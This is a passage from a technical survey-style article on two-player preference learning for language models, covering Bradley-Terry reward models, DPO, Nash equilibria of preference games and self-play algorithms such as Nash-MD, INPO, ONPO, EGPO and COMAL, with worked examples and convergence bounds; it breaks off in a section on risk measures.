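# Exploration and practical scaling in two-player preference learning from human feedback

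## What does it mean to train a language model as a player in a preference game?

Preference learning from human feedback is a stage in training language models. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and says which response is better. After many such comparisons, an algorithm adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of response more often. The method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to work that two groups published independently in 2011. They explain that the method is used because hand-written reward functions are hard to get right, and programs trained on a faulty one tend to exploit its loopholes. Most people can say which of two answers helped them more, even though nobody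 has a formula for a helpful answer.

Most training of this kind assumes that the comparisons reflect a hidden score for each response, and aims to produce a model whose responses score highly. A newer family of methods drops the score and treats training as a game between two policies. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each policy answers the prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and the aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Most of the game's parts come from the score-based methods, so this section explains those first.

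### From comparisons to a score

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers, which gives the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model: a network that reads a prompt and a single response and outputs a number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model connects these numbers to the choices people make:

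$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response is equally likely to be preferred, and a difference of $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ means that nine people in ten prefer the higher-scoring response. The odds multiply, so if people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they must prefer A to C by four to one. The model therefore cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

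In the last phase, reinforcement learning searches for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL strength β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

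### DPO: the same optimum without the reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning phase is laborious, since it needs several networks and fresh text from the model throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it that they call direct preference optimization, or DPO. The penalized objective above has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

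where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the policy and the reference policy, for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

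$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The policy also serves as its own reward model. Each gradient step raises the probability of $y^+$ and lowers that of $y^-$, with the largest weight on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order.

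A small β allows the policy to move very far from the reference policy, and fitting people's preferences sometimes requires this. For example, suppose people split nine to one on a pair of responses and β is 0.1. To fit that split exactly, the policy must change the odds between the two responses, relative to the reference policy, by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption in its loss. In its original form, it also trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so what it learns depends on which responses that set contains.

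### Replacing the score with a game

A preference model takes a prompt and two responses and gives the probability that the first is preferred. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret this probability, $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The only constraint is that $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ and $P(y' \succ y \mid x)$ add up to one. Bradley-Terry preferences satisfy it, and so do cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

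The source that answers comparison queries during training is usually called a preference oracle. It may be a person, a trained preference model, a prompted language model or a reward model. For each query, the oracle returns one verdict drawn according to the preference probability, not the probability itself.

Preference models are no harder to train than reward models and may be more accurate. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained one of each from the same base model on the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which the better answer is known. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the preference model got 94.8% of the reasoning pairs right, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, and the two were about level on chat. A 2-billion-parameter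 Gemma model showed a similar pattern. The evidence is modest because it covers only one benchmark and two base models, though Ye and colleagues had tuned the training settings mainly for the reward model, which may have given it an advantage.

To get from responses to policies, one averages over what each policy says:

$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid x),\; y' \sim \pi_2(\cdot \mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

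This is the win rate of $\pi_1$ against $\pi_2$, and it defines the preference game. Two players each pick a policy, and each receives that policy's win rate against the other's. The win rates sum to one, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A move is a distribution over responses for each prompt, and a player makes it by choosing the weights of a language model.

The Nash policy is the one that does best against its own worst opponent:

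$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1}\, \min_{\pi_2}\, P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2).$$

Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. Because both players have the same options, its worst-case win rate is exactly one half. When both players use it, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching alone. Older papers on learning from comparisons call this policy a von Neumann winner.

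### Three types of rater

Munos and colleagues give a small example in which the score and the game give different results. It has three responses and three types of rater. Each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. Type 1 always picks $y_2$ over $y_1$, type 2 always picks $y_1$ over $y_3$, and type 3 always picks $y_3$ over $y_2$. Type 1 makes up $1/3 - \varepsilon$ of the population, and types 2 and 3 make up $1/3 + \varepsilon/2$ each.

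Take ε = 0.1, so that the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. When $y_2$ meets $y_1$, every type 1 rater votes for $y_2$ and everyone else flips a coin, so $y_2$ wins with probability 0.233 + 0.767/2 = 0.617. The other entries follow in the same way. Each row below gives the win rates of one response:

| | against $y_1$ | against $y_2$ | against $y_3$ | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.692 | 0.525 |
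| $y_2$ | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.475 |
| $y_3$ | 0.308 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The population prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, $y_1$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_2$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, but a reward model will still fit scores to it. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each response the correct average win rate against the responses in the training data, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. If the data contain the three responses equally often, $y_1$ has the highest average, and the fitted scores are roughly 0.10 for $y_1$, 0 for $y_3$ and −0.10 for $y_2$. A policy that maximizes this reward always answers $y_1$. The scores imply that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ 55% of the time, but $y_1$ actually loses to $y_2$ 61.7% of the time.

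The reward model's ranking also depends on how often each response is sampled. If four fifths of the sampled responses were $y_1$ and the rest were split evenly, $y_2$ would have the highest average win rate and the reward model would rank it first, even if nobody's preferences changed. An ideal preference model avoids this problem because it estimates each pair separately, though a real one, trained on limited data, still does badly on pairs that rarely appear in that data.

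When three responses beat each other in a cycle, the Nash policy mixes them, giving each a probability proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The margins are 0.192 for $y_3$ over $y_2$, 0.192 for $y_1$ over $y_3$ and 0.117 for $y_2$ over $y_1$, so the equilibrium gives probability 0.383 to $y_1$, 0.383 to $y_2$ and 0.233 to $y_3$. Each response, and any mixture of them, wins exactly half the time against this policy.

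Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture fits a divided population better than a single answer does, and that it is more stable. As ε passes through zero, the Nash policy shifts smoothly, while the reward-maximizing policy jumps from always $y_1$ to always $y_2$. The stability argument seems right, but the diversity argument is weaker than it sounds. The mixture chooses answers at random, so a type 2 rater is as likely as anyone else to receive $y_3$. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shi and colleagues that no smooth, learnable transformation of pairwise preferences can in general make the unique equilibrium equal a chosen target distribution of human preferences. The Nash policy does guarantee an expected win rate of at least one half against any other policy.

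Majority preferences can form a circle even when each rater has a complete and consistent ranking rather than a single firm opinion. Munos and colleagues describe three people who rank the options, from best to worst, as $y_3, y_1, y_2$; $y_2, y_3, y_1$; and $y_1, y_2, y_3$. Two of the three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Whether real raters produce such circles often enough to matter is an empirical question.

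### Keeping both players near the reference policy

In practice the game keeps the KL penalty, and applies it to both players:

$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first player maximizes $J$ and the second minimizes it, so each is penalized for its own distance from the reference policy. The reasons for this penalty are much the same as before. Ye and colleagues stress that a learned preference model is accurate only locally, and that human labelers also make mistakes. Munos and colleagues write τ for β, and Ye and colleagues write $\eta^{-1}$, although η elsewhere usually means the step size of an update.

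With a positive β the equilibrium is unique, as Munos and colleagues prove, and both players use the same policy. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the condition it satisfies in terms of the model's logits (log-probabilities up to a constant). In terms of probabilities it reads

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^* \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

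This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, with the reward of a response replaced by its win rate against $\pi^*$ itself. The problem is harder because the quantity to maximize now depends on the policy being sought, whereas a reward function stays fixed during optimization. Algorithms therefore approach the equilibrium in rounds, usually by having the model play against some version of itself.

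The KL penalty also reduces the contrast in the three-response example, because it makes the reward-based solution a mixture too. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response probability one third, the penalized reward policy puts about 0.67 on $y_1$, 0.09 on $y_2$ and 0.24 on $y_3$. The equilibrium of the penalized game puts about 0.40 on $y_1$, 0.31 on $y_2$ and 0.28 on $y_3$. The two values of β are not really comparable, because the reward problem trades KL against a score in log-odds and the game trades it against a probability. A larger β in the reward problem would bring the answers closer together, but the reward policy always gives the least weight to $y_2$, even though $y_2$ beats $y_1$, the response with the most weight.

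Maximizing a score and maximizing a win rate can favor different policies even without circular preferences. In another example from Munos and colleagues, Bradley-Terry holds perfectly, with scores of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$ for responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. Suppose a constraint forces the policy to give $y_1$ twice the probability of $y_2$. The policy with the highest expected reward is then two thirds $y_1$ and one third $y_2$, yet a policy that always answers $y_3$ beats it 50 times in 99. The margin is tiny, but it shows that the two goals differ once anything restricts the policy. A KL penalty is a softer restriction.

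### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Since no score exists to report, progress in a preference game needs another yardstick. The duality gap of a policy asks how much the best opponent could gain against it:

$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi, \pi_2) = 2\left(\max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1, \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The second equality holds because the game is symmetric. In the three-response example without the penalty, always answering $y_1$ has a gap of 2 × (0.617 − 0.5) = 0.233. Choosing uniformly at random has a gap of 0.05, because $y_1$ wins 52.5% of the time against it, and the equilibrium mixture has a gap of zero. Nobody can compute the maximum over all opponents for a real language model, so experiments use win rates against a few opponents instead.

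Regret adds up shortfalls over a whole training run. If the learner uses policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_{T-1}$ in $T$ rounds, Nan and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(J(\pi, \pi_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

which is how much the best single opponent, fixed for the entire run, would have gained. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average of all the policies approaches equilibrium. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use a stricter definition in which the opponent may change every round, so that regret is the sum of half the duality gaps.

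The difference can be large. Suppose a learner answers only $y_1$ in 38.3% of rounds, only $y_2$ in another 38.3% and only $y_3$ in the other 23.3%. Ignoring the penalty, its regret against a fixed opponent is zero, since every fixed opponent breaks even over the run. Under the stricter definition, its regret is about 163 after 1,000 rounds, because in every round some opponent would have beaten it at least 61.7% of the time. A developer who plans to release only the final policy should care about the stricter number.

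### A known game and an unknown one

All the calculations above used a known table of win rates. Given such a table, the Nash policy can be computed, and a large literature studies how fast various update rules reach it. Ye and colleagues treat this step as a "Nash equilibrium oracle", an idealized routine that takes a preference function and a reference policy and returns the equilibrium. Nan and colleagues point out that most analyses of preference games consider only this problem, in which the game is fixed and known.

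Nobody training a language model knows the preference table in advance. In the protocol that Lee and colleagues study, the learner receives a prompt, chooses two policies, draws one response from each, and gets a single verdict from the oracle. Estimating just one entry of the table for one prompt takes many verdicts. A hundred verdicts on $y_1$ against $y_2$ would give a standard error of about 0.05, barely enough to distinguish 0.617 from 0.5. A thousand candidate responses make 499,500 pairs, so any practical method has to generalize to most pairs from the few it has seen, and those few depend on the policies the learner chose. An update rule that converges quickly on a known game can therefore fail on an unknown one if the learner never compares the pairs that matter.

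Two practical difficulties follow. First, the usual methods draw both responses in a comparison from the current policy, so they gather evidence about answers the model already tends to give, and a response it almost never produces can stay untested however good it is. Second, each round requires many responses. In the experiments of Nan and colleagues, a standard self-play method generated eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts per round, and all 160,000 had to be judged before the policy could be updated.

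## How does a model learn by playing against itself, and does the training settle?

The easiest case is a preference game whose win rates are all known. The learner keeps a single policy. In each round, it calculates how often each response beats that policy, then shifts probability towards the responses that win more often. This is called self-play because the current policy also supplies the opponent's responses. Whether the process converges to the Nash policy depends mostly on the size of these shifts and the strength of the KL penalty.

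### The mirror descent update

Almost all the methods below are versions of mirror descent, which Nemirovski and Yudin developed in the early 1980s for general optimization problems. In the penalized preference game it turns the current policy $\pi_t$ into

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\; \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

The formula leaves out the prompt because the same update applies to each prompt separately. The exponential gives more weight to responses that often beat the current policy, and a larger step size η strengthens this effect. With η = 1, it increases the weight of a response that wins 60% of the time, relative to one that wins 40%, by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ in one update. The first two factors form a weighted geometric average of the reference policy and the current policy. This average moves the policy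 back toward the reference by a fraction ηβ of their difference in log-probability.

The update is the exact solution of a small optimization problem:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \eta \sum_y \pi(y)\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

The last term keeps the new policy close to the current one. Setting ηβ = 1 removes this term, so the learner greedily jumps to the best penalized reply to the current policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* that this greedy rule is unstable and that in some games its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

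If the update leaves a policy unchanged, that policy satisfies the equilibrium condition from the previous section, $\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta)$. Training that keeps every response's probability above zero can therefore settle only at the Nash policy, but this doesn't guarantee that it gets there.

### Circling in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash policy plays each move a third of the time. Suppose the current policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a tie counts as half a win, paper wins 62.5% of the time against this policy, rock 50% and scissors 37.5%. The table shows one update with η = 1. Updates with a penalty use a uniform reference policy. The last row shows Nash-MD, a variant explained below.

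| | rock | paper | scissors | KL from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0566 |
| Mirror descent, no penalty | 0.498 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.0605 |
| Mirror descent, β = 0.1 | 0.481 | 0.292 | 0.227 | 0.0497 |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.1 | 0.481 | 0.288 | 0.231 | 0.0489 |

Without the penalty, the policy moves sideways, towards paper, and ends up slightly further from equilibrium. Once paper is common, scissors starts to win, and then rock again. The outward drift doesn't depend on the starting point, because the uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every opponent. By Jensen's inequality, an unpenalized update can therefore never reduce the KL divergence from the uniform policy to the current one. Near the equilibrium, with η = 1, a full cycle takes about 22 updates and the distance from equilibrium grows by about 4% per update. A smaller step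 slows the drift but doesn't reverse it.

The average of all the policies approaches equilibrium. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) bounds the average's duality gap after $T$ rounds by $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the starting one. But using that average means keeping every past model, so developers want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches equilibrium.

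The KL penalty can make the training settle. Linearizing the update around the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors shows that the policy spirals inwards if the step size η is below $2\beta/(\beta^2 + 1/12)$, where β is the strength of the penalty, and outwards if η is above it. This limit is about 2.1 for β = 0.1 and 0.24 for β = 0.01, so a weak penalty requires small steps.

Papers disagree on whether mirror descent converges only on average. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) says it does, though in the paper's own simulations mirror descent did about as well as the new method when β was large. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) proves that with the penalty and a step size η of at most $\beta/(\beta^2 + 0.5)$, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta\beta/2$ per update. *Magnetic Preference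 Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar result for an update that is equivalent to mirror descent with an adjusted step. The warnings about endless circling therefore apply to the game without a penalty, or to steps too large for the penalty.

How much play cycles also depends on the preferences. If $P(y \succ y')$ were one half plus a difference of scores, the same responses would be best against every opponent, and one greedy step would reach the equilibrium. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives a last-iterate convergence rate for mirror descent that adapts to how close preferences are to this additive form. When they are close enough, even the greedy version converges geometrically. In rock-paper-scissors, where preferences have no additive part, the greedy version settles near the equilibrium only if β exceeds about 0.29.

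### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues changed the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms the geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy that already appears in mirror descent:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta_t\beta}.$$

It then measures each response's win rate against this mixture, where mirror descent would use the current policy, and reweights the mixture accordingly:

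$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \tilde\pi_t(y)\, \exp\big(\eta_t\, P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)\big).$$

In the rock-paper-scissors table, changing the opponent makes little difference. Most of the improvement over unpenalized play comes from the pull towards the reference policy, which both penalized methods share.

The change does make the analysis clean. Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

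$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta_t \beta)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2.$$

The first term is progress and the second is the error from taking a finite step. With a constant step size the bound levels off at $2\eta/\beta$, and Zhou and colleagues saw this kind of plateau in simulation. To remove it, Munos and colleagues let the step size shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\beta(t+2))$, which gives

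$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\beta^2 (T+1)}.$$

At β = 0.1, this guarantees a KL of at most 0.1 only after about 8,000 updates, and even then the two policies can disagree on up to 22% of their probability. At equilibrium a player can't gain by switching to the reference policy, which implies $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 1/(2\beta)$, or 5 at β = 0.1. The theorem's bound is 200 after three updates and doesn't fall to 5 until about update 160, so before then it doesn't show that the trained policy is any closer to equilibrium than the reference policy it started from.

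These are worst-case figures, and later work improved them. By Liu and colleagues' theorem, plain mirror descent with a constant step reduces the KL from 5 to 0.1 in about 400 updates at the same β. Munos and colleagues had pointed out that their constant doesn't depend on the smallest probability in the reference policy, unlike the one in an earlier last-iterate result for mirror descent. Liu and colleagues' rate doesn't depend on it either, so experiments now support the mixed opponent more than the proof does.

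For a language model, nobody can sample exactly from the geometric mixture, because its normalizing constant is as intractable as DPO's $Z(x)$. The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, draws $y'$ from an approximation to a mixture with a fixed mixing weight $w$, draws $y$ from the current policy, and follows the policy gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big).$$

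Munos and colleagues tested several values of $w$ on a summarization task. The theorem covers neither the approximate mixture nor the fixed weight.

### From the formula to a training loss

A language model doesn't store a table of response probabilities that can be multiplied directly, so every practical method has to adjust the network's weights to move its policy towards $\pi_{t+1}$. The hard part is estimating $P(y \succ \pi_t)$, the probability that a response $y$ is preferred to a response sampled from the current policy.

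Swamy and colleagues' SPO (self-play preference optimization) treats preference results as a reward and leaves the update to standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which Wang and colleagues describe as forms of mirror descent. SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, uses regression. It samples several responses from $\pi_t$, estimates a win rate $\hat P$ for each, and minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)\Big)^2\right].$$

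This is the unpenalized update with one shortcut. The exact formula contains a normalizing constant, and SPPO replaces its logarithm with η/2, which is accurate for small steps because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. Zhang and colleagues point out in their paper on optimistic mirror descent that estimating one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 oracle queries, so in practice SPPO uses a rougher estimate for $\hat P$.

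INPO, the algorithm of *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoids estimating win rates at all. Taking the ratio of the update formula for two responses cancels the normalizing constant, as in DPO. Define

$$h_t(\pi, y, y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \eta\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} - (1-\eta\beta) \log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')}.$$

The policy $\pi_{t+1}$ is the one for which $h_t$ equals η times the difference between the two win rates. Zhang and colleagues show that one can get the same policy by sampling both responses from $\pi_t$, asking the oracle for a single verdict, and minimizing

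$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_t(\pi, y^+, y^-) - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2\right],$$

where $y^+$ won and $y^-$ lost. (They write η for the inverse of the step size used here.) The trick works because $y'$ is itself a random draw from $\pi_t$. One verdict on $y$ against $y'$ is then a noisy but unbiased reading of how $y$ does against the whole policy, and the noise averages out over the data.

The argument holds only if both responses are independent draws from $\pi_t$. Liu and colleagues followed INPO's published setup in their language-model runs, so the model instead generated five candidates per prompt, and the oracle picked the best and the worst as the pair. This probably gives a stronger training signal, but $\pi_{t+1}$ is no longer the exact minimizer of the loss.

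Zhang and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for the exact update behind INPO, with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T) \le 32C^2/(\beta^2(T+1))$, where $C = \max(B\beta, 1)$ and $B$ bounds the log-ratio between the policies and the reference policy. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified that the log-ratio stays bounded during training. It does for exact updates that start at the reference policy, because each update multiplies the old log-ratios by $1 - \eta\beta$ and adds at most $\eta$, so $B$ never exceeds $1/\beta$ and $C$ is 1. The objection is fair when a neural network only approximates the update.

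### Looking ahead: ONPO and EGPO

Plain self-play circles because it always responds to where the opponent was. ONPO, the algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' paper on optimistic mirror descent, extrapolates. Write $r_t(y)$ for the win rate of $y$ against $\pi_t$. ONPO keeps an auxiliary policy and makes two updates per round, which combine into

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, \exp\Big(\eta\big[r_t(y) + (r_t(y) - r_{t-1}(y))\big]\Big).$$

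The extra term assumes that the latest change in win rates will continue. If paper is winning less than it did a round ago, the learner starts playing it less often before it begins to lose. Both updates use the same batch of comparisons, so looking ahead requires a second fit but no new queries.

ONPO targets the game without a KL penalty. After $T$ rounds, its average policy has a duality gap of at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$. With three responses and a uniform start, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 after 84 rounds, while the bound for ordinary mirror descent requires about 7,000. The final policy converges geometrically if the equilibrium is unique, but the rate depends on the game and isn't specified in the theorem. Both results assume exact win rates.

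EGPO, from Zhou and colleagues, uses extragradient steps, an older idea from optimization. It makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, then goes back to $\pi_t$ and makes the real update with those win rates. In the rock-paper-scissors example without a penalty, an extragradient update lowers the KL divergence from 0.0566 to 0.0530, whereas the ordinary update raised it to 0.0605.

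For the penalized game, Zhou and colleagues prove that the final policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T)\big] \le (1-\eta\beta)^T\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_0) + \frac{4\sigma^2 \log(3|\mathcal{Y}|)}{\beta},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the estimated win rates. The convergence is geometric and, unusually for this literature, the theorem allows for an oracle that returns noisy verdicts. Both terms are less favorable than they look. The step size must stay below $1/(\beta + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1)$, so the guaranteed speed falls as the number of responses grows. At β = 0.1, getting from a KL of 5 to 0.1 with exact win rates takes about 280 updates with three responses and about 78,000 with a thousand. As for noise, bringing the second term down to 0.1 with three responses takes about 220 verdicts on every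 response in every update.

Zhou and colleagues also rewrite the update as the gradient of a squared loss, which avoids solving an inner optimization problem in each round. In this loss, the responses being adjusted are sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Text sampled this way would be gibberish, so they instead sample from the current policy at a high temperature, which the theorem does not cover.

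### Solving an easier game first

Most of these proofs treat the policy as a table with one adjustable entry per response. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study policies whose probabilities depend on shared parameters, as in a neural network, and an oracle that returns single verdicts. They first analyze a simple self-play policy gradient, which is equivalent to online IPO. They prove that the final policy converges with high probability if β is large enough relative to how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. They can't tell whether this condition reflects a real instability or a weakness of the proof.

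Their remedy adds a second KL penalty, of strength β′, towards a recent copy of the policy. The learner approximately solves the game with this added penalty, replaces the copy with the solution, and repeats. This procedure, called the proximal point method, keeps the original equilibrium as its target because the extra penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing. Mirror Prox, which Nemirovski proposed in 2004, approximates each step with two well-chosen best-response steps. Tiapkin and colleagues cite it as motivation but use a longer run of gradient steps instead.

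A larger β′ makes each intermediate game easier but slows overall progress. In their synthetic experiment, they set β′ to 10β, which gives each intermediate game a total KL strength of 11β and guarantees only about 5% improvement per outer step. Their practical algorithm, Nash Prox, replaces the occasional copy with a moving average of the network's weights. It had the lowest error in that experiment, averaged over 25 random seeds, while EGPO's single trial step wasn't enough to stabilize a neural network.

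### Moving the reference policy

The game was meant to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, but the equilibrium of a game with KL penalties may not meet that standard. Wang and colleagues' MPO and Liu and colleagues' COMAL address this in nearly the same way. Both approach the equilibrium of a penalized game, make the result the new reference policy, and repeat. MPO changes the reference after a fixed number of updates. The policies still approach the equilibrium of the original, unpenalized game because each penalized game's solution is at least as close to it, in KL divergence, as the previous one.

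Liu and colleagues show that approximate solutions are good enough if each stage makes sufficient progress. Their theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial policy can produce. Real models will hardly ever meet this condition, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string, and an equilibrium can't include a response that loses to it more than half the time. The result may hold without the condition, since Wang and colleagues' theorem for exactly solved games requires only that the starting policy give every response some probability.

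Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a game with three responses in which b beats a 90% of the time, c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. At equilibrium, each player chooses a and c with probability 4/11 each and b with probability 3/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all circled away from this equilibrium, and SPPO's duality gap was still above roughly 0.2 after 4,000 updates. INPO settled on the penalized equilibrium instead, which leaves a constant gap. COMAL's gap fell to around $10^{-11}$.

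How much INPO loses depends on β. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the penalized equilibrium of this game gives a, b and c probabilities of about 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The best opponent, which always answers c, beats it 51.2% of the time. A developer might well accept that to stay near a trusted reference policy.

| Method | Game | What the proof gives for the final policy | Win rates |
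|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | penalized | KL of at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ | exact |
| INPO | penalized | KL of at most $32C^2/(\beta^2(T+1))$, with bounded log-ratios | exact |
| ONPO | original | geometric convergence at an unstated rate, if the equilibrium is unique | exact |
| EGPO | penalized | geometric convergence down to a noise floor | noisy but unbiased |
| EGPO with small β | original | gap ε after a number of updates of order $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$, up to logarithms | exact |
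| Proximal point | penalized | gap ε after $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$ comparisons, up to constants and logarithms | single verdicts |
| MPO | original | convergence in the limit | exact |
| COMAL | original | convergence in the limit, if an equilibrium covers every response | exact |

The proximal point entry comes closest to the conditions of real training, but its proof also assumes a well-behaved parameterization, and nobody has shown that language models meet that assumption.

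### Caring about bad outcomes as well as the average

All of these methods maximize an average win rate. Suppose one response wins half the time against each of the opponent's responses, while another always beats half of them and always loses to the rest. Both have the same average. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a convex risk measure, a tool from mathematical finance that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One such measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst cases. Over the worst half of the opponent's responses, the first response has a win rate of 0.5 and the second has a win rate of 0.

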